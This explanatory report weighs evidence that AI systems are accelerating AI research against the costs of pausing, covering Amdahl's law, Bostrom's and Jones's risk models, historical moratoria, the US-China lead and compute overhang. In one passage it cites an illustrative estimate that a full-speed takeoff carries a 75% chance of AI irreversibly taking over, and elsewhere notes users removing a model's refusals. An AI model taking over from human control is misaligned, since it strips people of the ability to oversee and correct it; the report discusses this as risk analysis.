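# Acting Too Early or Too Late on Signs of AI Takeoff

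## What are the signs of an AI takeoff, and what choice do they pose?

An AI takeoff is a period in which AI progress speeds up sharply because AI systems do the research that improves AI. The AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI already hand a growing share of that research to their own systems. Some researchers read the companies' figures as the start of a takeoff, while others think they reflect useful software and a good deal of marketing. Governments and companies may have to decide whether to restrain AI development before anyone knows who is right. They could halt a valuable technology for nothing, or wait for proof until some of the means of responding are gone.

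People call a very fast takeoff an intelligence explosion. The phrase comes from the early computer scientist I. J. Good. In a 1964 passage quoted in *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), he wrote that the first smarter-than-human machine would set off such an explosion and leave human intelligence "far behind". Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing and building their own successors with little human input. That term describes who does the work, while "takeoff" describes how fast it goes, and either can happen without the other. A company could fully automate its research and still be held up waiting for chips, and progress could speed up sharply while people still choose every research direction.

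### How AI research could feed on itself

People build frontier models, the most capable AI models of their day, by writing code, running experiments and deciding which ideas to try next. Only thousands of researchers do this work, according to *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 GovAI paper whose many authors include Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist. Software that could do the same job could run in many copies at once, which, according to the paper, could add the equivalent of millions more researchers. Those copies would find better training methods, which would produce a more capable model, and copies of that model would be better researchers still.

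Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three such loops. In the first, AI improves AI software, such as algorithms and training data. In the second, AI improves chip design, and in the third, it helps produce more chips. The software loop needs no new factories, so most of the worry about a sudden takeoff is about that loop.

The loop may not speed up. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so each generation of AI researchers faces a harder problem than the one before. Generations arrive faster only if the extra labor outweighs the extra difficulty; otherwise, the gaps between them lengthen and the burst fades. Each generation also has to be trained, and a three-month training run takes three months whoever designed it. Olson (2026) reported in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that GovAI itself calls an explosion far from certain,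 citing limits on computing power, tasks that resist automation, diminishing returns and slow training runs.

### What companies and evaluators have measured

The most direct sign is the share of research that AI does with only high-level supervision. According to GovAI, Anthropic put this share at 1% of its internal AI research and development in March 2026 and 26% in August. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents it as one of three measurements that would let the public see inside AI companies. The jump is startling for five months, but it is one company's measurement of itself over a very short history. The share also measures work rather than progress, and the quarter of the work that AI can do nearly alone may well be the easier quarter. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its systems routinely complete research tasks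 that would take its staff days. It has also written that it sees "early signs" of recursive self-improvement, which *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes alongside a range of more skeptical reactions.

Code output is a weaker sign of takeoff, though it gets more attention. Claude wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, gave some reasons in July. AI code may be more than twice as long as human code for the same function. Some of it is also low-stakes code that nobody would have written before, which might be worth 5% to 20% as much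 as normal code.

Anthropic also polled 130 of its research staff in March, and the median respondent estimated a fourfold gain in output from the company's Mythos Preview model. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. Even a real fourfold gain in labor would not make AI progress four times faster, because experiments still need computing time. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that it would take about a fivefold speedup in labor to double the pace of overall progress.

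Another sign is the length of the tasks that models can complete. METR gives models tasks that people have also done, and estimates the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. For the best Claude model of March 2024, that length was about four minutes. A year later it was an hour and a half, and a year after that it was 12 hours. It used to double every seven months and now doubles roughly every four. The recent estimates are uncertain. Cotra (2026) pointed out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% interval around the 12-hour estimate runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's collection held few tasks that long.

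METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in its November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at work that required judgment. When METR asked the models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

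The weightiest evidence so far came out on November 5. METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and going through internal data, and they concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) collects the numbers:

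- METR would not be surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3.
- On a combined index of benchmark scores, growth since October 2025 ran at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9.
- With models from all developers included, the figure fell to 1.4.
- METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

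Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence about AI takeoff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

The doubling also matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold there. The company counts its progress as dramatically accelerated once capabilities advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, provided that AI is a plausible cause. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, it said it had plausibly passed that factor, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). By early November it was saying in its stock-market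 filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic has already crossed it.

Forecasters have also updated their timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that, based on METR's estimates, AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of their scenario *AI 2027*. They now expect AI to surpass teams of the best human AI researchers sometime in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. A week later, in *Our latest work*, the research group Epoch AI reported evidence that points the other way. It tested six models on real tasks from its staff's work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its capability index.

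### Why the same figures fit three futures

Progress in AI has sped up before for reasons that had little to do with AI doing research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its index to April 2024, about when developers turned to reasoning models and to reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster growth in task lengths to the same changes. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable fraction of computing budgets and can no longer expand so quickly. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. But METR also thinks that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025, and its 80% figure is a guess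 about the present.

Even if the guess is right, Anthropic describes three possible futures. In the first, the trend stalls because returns diminish, chips or electricity run short, or good research judgment turns out to need some new idea. In the second, the gains compound while people go on setting directions and judging results. In the third, AI systems become capable of full recursive self-improvement, and the supply of computing power determines the pace of progress. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely and thinks the world is probably heading into the second future.

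The main reason to doubt that speedups in parts of the work add up to an explosion is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a share *p* of a job runs *s* times faster, the whole job runs

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Make 80% of AI research ten times faster and the whole goes about 3.6 times faster. Make that 80% instantaneous and the whole still goes only five times faster, because the untouched fifth now takes all the time. Anthropic has already run into this: Claude produces so much code that human review has become a bottleneck.

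The formula also shows why a modest speedup today is weak evidence against a dramatic one later. If automated tasks take no time, automating 80% of the work allows at most a fivefold speedup, while 95% allows twentyfold and 99% a hundredfold. Most of the acceleration comes from automating the last few tasks, so a company on its way to full automation and one about to get stuck could report similar speedups for quite a while.

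Much therefore depends on the tasks that people still do, chiefly deciding what is worth trying. Anthropic picked 129 moments from real research sessions because the researcher had gone off course, and asked its models for a next step. A Claude judge that could see how each session ended preferred the best model's suggestion to the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But on 127 other moments, where the human's move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Judging by these results and METR's useless evaluations, models seem to be improving at this from a low base, and nobody has shown how far the improvement will go.

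Experts disagree about whether AI is heading for a takeoff. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers and found staff at frontier companies and academics divided over explosive growth. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said that more AI-written code suggests a helpful technology rather than "a great leap". The article also notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing days before its warning in June. METR's assessment has since weakened the suspicion that the claimed acceleration is only a sales pitch, but the redactions prevent anyone from ruling it out.

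### Responses from cheap to drastic

The least disruptive response is to gather more information. Governments can require companies to report how much of their research AI does and how fast capabilities grow, and can place auditors inside them. Most of Field and colleagues' interviewees favored such transparency measures but disagreed about fixed red lines.

Trial restrictions are somewhat more burdensome. For a limited time, a government might require certain high-stakes AI research experiments to run on isolated networks, with monitors who can shut the experiments down. Pacing goes further by deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capabilities, for instance with a speed limit. A pause is the most extreme measure. It stops work that raises the capabilities of the most advanced models, and is meant to be temporary.

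Pauses differ in how many developers they cover. A single company could stop immediately, but Anthropic expects this would mostly change which company leads. A national pause would bind only the developers in one country. An international halt would need leading companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions and prove it to one another, though training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. The parties would also have to agree on what triggers the halt, what ends it and who adjudicates. Giansiracusa puts the odds of any slowdown at zero.

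### The four outcomes

Reduce the choice to drastic action or none, and the state of the world to takeoff or none, and four outcomes remain.

| | A takeoff is under way | No takeoff is under way |
|---|---|---|
| **Drastic action now** | Timely response: society gains time to deal with a real takeoff | False alarm: society bears the cost of a pause and averts nothing |
| **No drastic action now** | Belated response: action begins after some options have gone | Justified restraint: development continues and nobody pays for a pause |

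Decision-makers choose a row of the table without knowing which column applies, so they must rely on their credence, the probability they assign to a takeoff being under way. The table simplifies the choice. Action and acceleration both come in degrees, and METR's range of 1.3 to 3 includes both a mild quickening and something close to an emergency. A timely response can also fail if a government pauses development and then wastes the time. A government that waits can still watch and act later, so waiting is a mistake only if a real takeoff removes options in the meantime.

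The columns also concern takeoff, not disaster, though people often confuse the two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but called it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A takeoff might go well if the models turn out to be trustworthy and help solve the safety problems they raise, and a catastrophe might happen without a takeoff, for example through a cyberattack with ordinary models.

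Because of this difference, someone who thinks a takeoff is less likely can have more reason to act. Suppose one person is 60% sure that a takeoff is under way and thinks an unrestrained takeoff has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. For that person, the risk of catastrophe from a takeoff is 6%. A second person is only 20% sure that a takeoff is under way but thinks an unrestrained one has a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe, which makes the risk 10%. If both believe that a pause would remove the same fraction of the risk, the second person has the stronger case for pausing.

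## What is forgone if AI development pauses on a false alarm?

During a pause, people could keep using existing models, and companies could keep building products with them. Much of the benefit of these models has yet to arrive, because businesses and hospitals take years to change how they work. A pause forgoes what only better models could have done, and if it is truly temporary, it mostly delays those benefits. A one-year pause would delay each later advance by up to a year.

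Pausing on a false alarm would probably mean losing some of the software, science and profit that the next model or two would have produced. The effect on health would likely be small at first. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) doubts that AI just short of human-level generality would cut death rates quickly, because new treatments would still have to go through clinical trials and then reach many people. The larger claimed losses from delay involve superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, which might cure most diseases and reverse aging. In a false alarm, that technology is further away than it looked, but a pause could still postpone it.

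### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom starts from the fact that people now alive have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that superintelligence would hold everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07% a year. Average life expectancy would then be 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, launching it now gives people more expected years than never launching it whenever

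(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97%.

The break-even risk is that high almost entirely because superintelligence is assumed to give people 1,400 years of life. If it gave them 60 years, instead of the 40 they would have without it, the break-even risk would be 33%. If it also made each year twice as good, the break-even risk would be 67%.

The comparison between launching now and never launching does not cover a temporary pause, in which the lives lost are those of people who die while waiting. Bostrom puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, which makes 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the world's population. If the technology would otherwise have been ready and would have worked, a year's delay therefore lowers the average person's chance of living to use it by a little under one percentage point. Measured in life expectancy, cutting the risk of catastrophe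 by one percentage point would make up for that loss. Bostrom's own formulas give a loss about three times as large, because they use a constant death rate of 2.5% a year to match an average of 40 remaining years of life. In a false alarm, the delay averts no catastrophe, so nothing offsets the loss.

Bostrom does not use the 97% figure to argue for racing ahead. He writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he leaves the interests of future generations to other work. The simple comparison leaves out the chance that waiting makes the launch safer. His fuller models include that chance and often favor a short pause once the technology is nearly ready.

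### Whose years count?

Most of the criticism concerns his decision to count only the interests of existing people, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. Critics point out that existing people also want their children to have good lives and humanity to continue. If everyone became infertile but lived happily to the end, a sum of existing people's years would show no loss, yet practically any politician would call it a catastrophe. One reader reran the model with people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations, and found the results very sensitive to the change. Another noticed that, by the model's arithmetic, killing 97% of humanity today to give the other 3% their 1,400 years would be a gain, since 3% of 1,400 is 42, which is more than 40.

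Bostrom replied that he treats the person-affecting view as one of several moral views that deserve weight, not as the whole truth about ethics, and wants to know which choice it favors. He added that governments act more for their present citizens than for everyone who might ever live, citing how little they spend on storing nuclear waste and the large debts they leave to their successors. He accepts that concern for children favors a later launch, but thinks that concern for aging parents favors an earlier one and that the two roughly cancel out.

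These replies are a fair defense of doing the calculation but a much weaker defense of using it to set policy, because a person's concern for their parents does not cancel out the wish for humanity to continue. Critics also said he gives too little weight to other ways to extend life. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify waiting longer for superintelligence.

### How much risk is growth worth?

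*The A.I. Dilemma*, by the economist Charles Jones (2023), weighs the economic growth AI could bring against the risk of human extinction. In his simpler model, a planner chooses how many years to run a powerful AI in order to maximize expected welfare. Each year raises consumption by 10%, compared with about 2% in normal times, and carries a 1% risk of extinction. Jones says he made up the 1% figure for illustration.

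The planner should keep going until

value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly extinction risk

By the usual estimates, a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is now worth about six years of consumption. That is below the planner's threshold of ten, so the planner runs the AI until people are rich enough to reach it.

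How long the planner runs the AI depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number, γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. The planner runs the AI for 40 years, multiplies consumption by 55 and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and the planner stops after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. When γ is 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, with a 2% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the planner never turns the AI on in any of these cases, because the right side falls to 5 and life is already worth 6.

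Higher values of γ favor caution because they put a ceiling on well-being. With γ at 2 and Jones's other numbers, an average American life today scores 6 and a life of infinite wealth scores 7, on a scale where death scores 0. Few people would risk losing 6 points to gain at most 1.

His second model reduces the choice to a single decision, with all the extinction risk arriving at once. It also allows for AI halving the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest extinction risk at which the planner would still adopt AI.

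| What AI brings | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35.0% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 95.1% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

In the columns for γ = 2 and γ = 3, going from fast growth to infinite wealth hardly matters, while halving the death rate matters a great deal, because longer life does not run into the ceiling. If these values of γ are about right, the main thing a pause could forgo is extra years of life, and lost growth would be much less important. Bostrom's point about clinical trials suggests that fairly little would be lost in a short pause on a false alarm, but that the loss would grow if the pause lasted long enough to delay real medical breakthroughs.

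Jones's model leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024) extended the model to include pauses. After correcting an error in his code in August 2025, Houlden found that some pause was optimal for certain parameter values.

### If future generations count

Bostrom had reached almost the opposite conclusion in his 2003 essay "Astronomical Waste", where he counted everyone who could ever live. He estimated that the stars in our region of the universe could support so many people that each second of delay in settling them prevents more than ten trillion potential lives.

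Preventing extinction still matters far more than avoiding delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes only a minute share of what is possible, while extinction wastes all of it. Bostrom calculated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By that estimate, a one-year pause on a false alarm does about as much harm as raising the risk of extinction by a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

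The 2003 essay and the 2026 paper are consistent because they count different people. Accepting the earlier conclusion requires counting the lives of people who may never exist, giving the distant future full weight, and assuming that a civilization that starts later would be just as good. Many people hesitate to accept at least one of these.

Giving later generations more weight can favor either more caution or less. When Jones does this, with γ at 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI only makes people richer. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30.4% to 91.2%, because later generations also live longer.

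### The money already committed

The financial stakes are more immediate. Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon forecast capital spending of $720 billion to $740 billion for 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026). The analyst firm TrendForce forecasts that capital spending by nine American and Chinese cloud companies will total $957 billion in 2026, about double the year before, and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

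The losses from a pause would come from half-finished data centers, canceled orders, and debts that borrowers planned to repay with revenue from better models. None of the sums above measures these losses. Big technology companies had already put more than $1 trillion into AI infrastructure by July (Morales, 2026, *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*), and that money is spent whether or not development stops. Chips bought to train new models can run existing ones, and money not yet spent can go elsewhere.

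Those losses could spread to the wider economy. *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (Lawder, 2026) reports an International Monetary Fund forecast that the world economy will grow by 3.1% this year, helped by strong AI investment, despite the energy shock from war in the Middle East. TrendForce's figures imply that the nine companies raised their spending by about $490 billion in 2026, roughly 0.4% of world output. If a halt reversed that rise and no other spending replaced it, world growth would be noticeably lower for a year, and a stock-market crash would reduce it further. *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that IMF officials already worry about an AI-related market correction. But the pause would not cause all of this damage, because investors who were betting on a takeoff will lose money anyway if none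 is under way.

### Pauses that never end

These losses assume that the pause ends, and even a small chance that it never does could outweigh them. By the estimate above, delaying radical life extension by a year lowers the average person's chance of living to see it by a little under one percentage point. A 1% chance that the pause becomes permanent is a greater loss than that. The gap is far wider for someone who counts future generations, since a permanent ban might forfeit much of the same future that extinction would.

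Each time a pause was due to end, officials might find a reason to extend it. Bostrom lists this among fourteen ways that a pause could backfire, and compares it to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait another minute. He expects competition between developers to prevent this in most cases, and worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion. The economist Robin Hanson (2026), in *this time is always different*, argues that people who block a big change have typically blocked it indefinitely. He says no committee has ever had the power to hold back a change until it looked good, and then allow it.

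A temporary pause can become permanent. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the German government ordered a three-month nuclear moratorium, which became a complete phase-out. In 2014, the United States stopped funding some experiments that make viruses more dangerous, but it resumed funding them in 2017 under a new review process.

The best-known counterexample is recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different species. In July 1974, biologists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that might create new germs. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, the request covered only the experiments they thought most dangerous, such as work with animal tumor viruses. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that researchers everywhere complied. In February 1975, about 150 scientists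 met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume the work under strict safety rules. Within a few years, experience had shown that the dangers were minimal.

The biologists had paused on what turned out to be a false alarm, and the National Library of Medicine concludes that this slowed progress only briefly. But Fredrickson, who ran the National Institutes of Health during the dispute, describes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) about five years of angry hearings, draft laws and attempts to stop the research in court afterward. Congress passed none of the bills, but the fight shows how a short pause can lead people to demand a longer one.

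A handful of cases are too few to establish the odds for AI. The DNA moratorium was narrow, and the scientists who ran it wanted to get back to work. A broad halt that politicians imposed on an industry the public feared would have neither advantage. Hanson also doubts that anyone would learn much during a pause, because most knowledge about AI comes from using it. Researchers could still study existing models, but not the more capable ones that had prompted the alarm.

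The rule for ending a pause may matter more than its planned length. Berg's group tied its moratorium to a conference, which gave the scientists an occasion to end it. An AI pause could similarly be set to expire on a fixed date unless governments renewed it. If it instead lasted until companies proved their models safe, it might never end, because nobody yet knows how to prove that.

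## Would a pause hand the lead to rivals or store up a sudden jump?

Even a pause that ends on schedule could leave the world worse off. While the leading companies pause, less careful developers might overtake them. Chips and research ideas might also accumulate, causing a sudden jump in progress when the pause ends. The first risk depends mostly on who pauses, and the second on what work continues during the pause.

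### How far ahead is the United States?

*How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project (the group behind *AI 2027*), puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months, measured by how long ago American models could first do what the best Chinese models do now. It also estimates that China would need about a year to reach today's American level if the United States halted.

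The figures differ because Chinese companies train their models partly on the outputs of American ones, which is called distillation, and use methods that American researchers found first. If the Americans stopped, there would be nothing new to copy. By these estimates, China would take 12 months to make the progress that American companies made in four to eight, which is between a third and two-thirds of their speed.

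The one-year figure is a judgment rather than a measurement. Existing American models would presumably stay on sale during a pause, and Chinese companies could keep distilling them until their own models were as good. The Chinese companies don't admit to distilling American models on a large scale. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused the Chinese company Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models.

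Independent tests better support the shorter figure. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as an American model released eight months earlier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) matched another Chinese model with an American one released six months earlier.

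Other comparisons make the lead look tiny, but a small difference in scores can hide a difference of many months, particularly on tests where every leading model scores near the maximum. Stanford University's AI Index reported in April that the performance gap had "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026). The choice of tests also matters. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was only two months behind. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, and some were not public. V4 Pro scored 90% on a public set of science questions, against 96% for the best American model, but only 44% against 78% on CAISI's unpublished programming test.

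*How far behind are open models?* finds the same pattern for open-weight models, which anyone can download and which include the leading Chinese ones. They trail by four to six months on public tests and by eight to ten on private ones. Any such figure is imprecise because companies release models months apart. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous writer scaling01 notes that the size of the gap depends on whether one compares a Chinese model with the American release just above it, the one just below it or a smooth trend line.

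A lead of six to eight months therefore seems more believable than a lead of almost nothing, and it may be growing. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that chip export controls and a crackdown on distillation could widen the gap to nine months. During a takeoff, chips could matter more than any of these test scores. A country with more chips can run more copies of an AI researcher and get more research done, so a rival with nearly equal models but far fewer chips might quickly fall behind.

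### The case against stopping alone

Anthropic thinks an effective slowdown would probably be good for the world, but that one that only lets the "least cautious actors" catch up could leave everyone less safe. It expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Without verification, each developer has a strong reason to cheat, since whoever continues while the others stop could take the lead. Bostrom adds that a pause with an exemption for national security could push the work from civilian companies into the military, where the public would see less of it.

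This argument assumes that the followers are less careful than the leaders, and there is some evidence that they are. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused to develop working exploits for software flaws when the request wasn't openly malicious. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. Because its weights are public, users can remove the refusals it does make. But safeguards against misuse are weak evidence of how carefully a company would supervise AI systems that do its research. CAISI is also part of the US government, which has a stake in the comparison.

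How much of a lead a pause gives up depends on how many competitors it covers. An American company that stops alone could lose its place within a few months, because its closest rivals are other American companies. Bostrom calls this kind of pause "burning lead" and finds it relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself once a competitor catches up. But he thinks it is unclear who is ahead, and that any lead is only a few months. If the US government stopped every American company at once, the main rival would be China, and the US might be able to pause for a year before losing its lead.

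The AI Futures Project thinks a national slowdown would be worthwhile even if China never joined. It expects that Chinese companies would slow down too, because they would have nothing new to copy, and that the United States could speed up again if China were about to pull ahead. For illustration, the group supposes that a full-speed takeoff carries a 75% chance of AI irreversibly taking over, and that strict safety rules could cut this to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead. These numbers aren't arbitrary, but the group says it is highly uncertain about both takeoff speed and how hard it is to make AI safe.

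Its argument about security relies on fewer guesses. American AI companies cannot yet keep out a determined state's hackers. If one of them races to build superhuman AI and China steals the model a week later, the company's lead lasts only a week. A company that slowed down and fixed its security first might build the same model months later and prevent its theft. But a ban on training does not by itself make companies use the time to improve their security.

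A pause on a false alarm would use up some of this slack for nothing. If the one-year figure is right, a six-month halt would let China close half the gap, leaving less of the lead for when a real takeoff began. The lead might grow back, especially if export controls keep China short of chips, but perhaps not in time. The AI Futures Project accepts that pausing early would seem to leave less room to pause later, but argues that better security could more than make up for the loss.

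### How an overhang builds up

An overhang is a stock of unused chips or methods that builds up during a pause and allows a sudden jump when it ends. Suppose a government bans frontier training for a year. Factories keep making chips, so developers have more and better ones at the end of the year than at the start. If the computing power available for a training run doubles every six months, then after 12 months it has grown by a factor of

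2^(12/6) = 4

The first run after the pause can therefore use four times as much computing power as the last run before it. Without a pause, developers would have reached the same scale by the same date, but they would first have trained a model with twice the original computing power, and researchers would have had six months to study it. An overhang is dangerous because developers skip that intermediate model, not because AI ends up more advanced than it would have been without a pause.

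Better algorithms have the same effect without any new chips. If researchers spend the year finding methods that need half as much computing power for the same result, the first run after the pause will have eight times the effective computing power of the last run before it.

A pause would also produce products that nobody has tried with a stronger model. Companies would spend the time building software that lets existing models work on their own for longer, and they might stockpile training data. They could then combine a new model with all of this immediately. The public would encounter the stronger model and the better software at the same time, without a chance to get used to anything in between.

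Multiplying the gains that build up during a pause can exaggerate the jump that follows. In the comments on the forum post *against argument from overhang risk*, one reader imagined a three-year pause with three new generations of chips, each four times better than the last, for a 64-fold gain. Equal progress in algorithms would contribute another factor of 64. If developers also doubled their spending on the largest run each year, that would contribute a factor of eight, making the first run after the pause about 32,000 times larger. But the reader used Nvidia's gaming chips as a guide, and their generations have come about two years apart rather than one. Investors also seem unlikely to keep doubling their spending on something that governments had forbidden for three years.

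### Would the jump really come?

The post itself argues that developers would catch up only partly, because a pause reduces demand for the chips, factories, research and recruits that go into new models. It also points out that an overhang takes time away from safety researchers only if developers use it up faster than AI would otherwise have advanced. Suppose the last stretch before superintelligence would have taken two years without a pause. If developers need two years to use up the overhang afterward, researchers lose nothing and gain the length of the pause, but if developers need only three months, researchers lose most of their time with nearly superhuman models.

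The point about demand is much stronger for long pauses than for short ones. Chip factories take years to build and companies order well ahead, so a one-year halt would barely change how many chips exist when it ends. Companies would also still need chips to run existing models. Under the simplest pause the AI Futures Project describes, they would have to use all their computing power to serve outside customers. This would protect their revenue and make a false alarm less costly. But it would also give them a reason to keep buying chips, so the pause that hurts companies least would probably leave the largest overhang.

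Whether algorithms keep improving during a pause depends on what it forbids. If it covers only the largest training runs, researchers can carry on with smaller ones, and hobbyists can keep finding ways to run models faster on their own machines. One commenter on the post guessed that about 90% of the overhang problem would remain. If companies could not use their chips for research at all, their staff could still think up new methods but could not check which ones work at scale. Some discoveries also depend on earlier ones, so researchers would have to make them in order after the pause, however many chips they had. AI systems that do research make this harder to predict, because they could test far more small ideas in a year than people could alone.

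There are few historical examples of an overhang. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reports a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress for steady growth, then a halt caused by something outside the technology, then a rapid return to the old trend. The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 with the Second World War and, apart from a record in 1947, did not really resume until 1963. In the meantime, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft. Once drivers put them in cars, the record rose rapidly for two years, but it never quite reached the old trend and soon stalled again.

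The other candidates for an overhang were weaker. Progress in fiber-optic cables paused and then caught up, but the pause came from an engineering problem that took three simultaneous changes to solve. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which gives no sign that a backlog of better brewing methods had made alcohol much cheaper. Nuclear power was getting cheaper in the 1960s, until stricter safety rules reversed the trend. Even people who want looser rules hope only to return to 1960s costs, not to reach the lower costs that the old trend would have produced by now. The researcher allowed, in a reply on the forum copy of *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, that something like an overhang might have occurred in the US Navy between the world wars, but not in the other great powers' navies.

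AI Impacts concludes that a pause could plausibly create an overhang, a sudden jump when the pause ends, but that AI progress would more likely resume at its old pace or a slower one. It argues that bans seldom end completely and that they drive away investors and, more slowly, talented people. Progress in the main input also slows when a big customer disappears.

That last reason also explains the exception. Racing cars were a negligible part of the market for jet engines, so engine makers kept improving them whether or not anyone was chasing the land speed record. AI chips would also keep improving during a pause if businesses kept paying to use existing models. So this one case is a better guide to a short AI pause than its rarity suggests. Many of the several hundred graphs had no clear trend to return to, so they are weak evidence either way. For a one-year pause, it seems reasonable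 to expect most of the chip overhang and an unknown part of the algorithmic overhang.

### Ending a pause without a jump

Governments could lift the limits gradually. In the example above, they could restart training at its pre-pause size and double the cap every three months. The available computing power would keep doubling every six months, so the cap would catch up with it after a year, at 16 times the pre-pause level. Developers would pass through all the sizes they had skipped, at twice the usual pace instead of in one leap. But a one-year pause would then hold developers back for two years, and any rival that never paused would get the extra year too.

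The AI Futures Project suggests that after a full pause, regulators set quotas on how companies use their computing power. Companies might have to use at least 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. They would have to publish the safety research, so a company that disguised other work as safety research would give its discoveries to competitors. Regulators would adjust the quotas as they measured how fast capabilities were growing.

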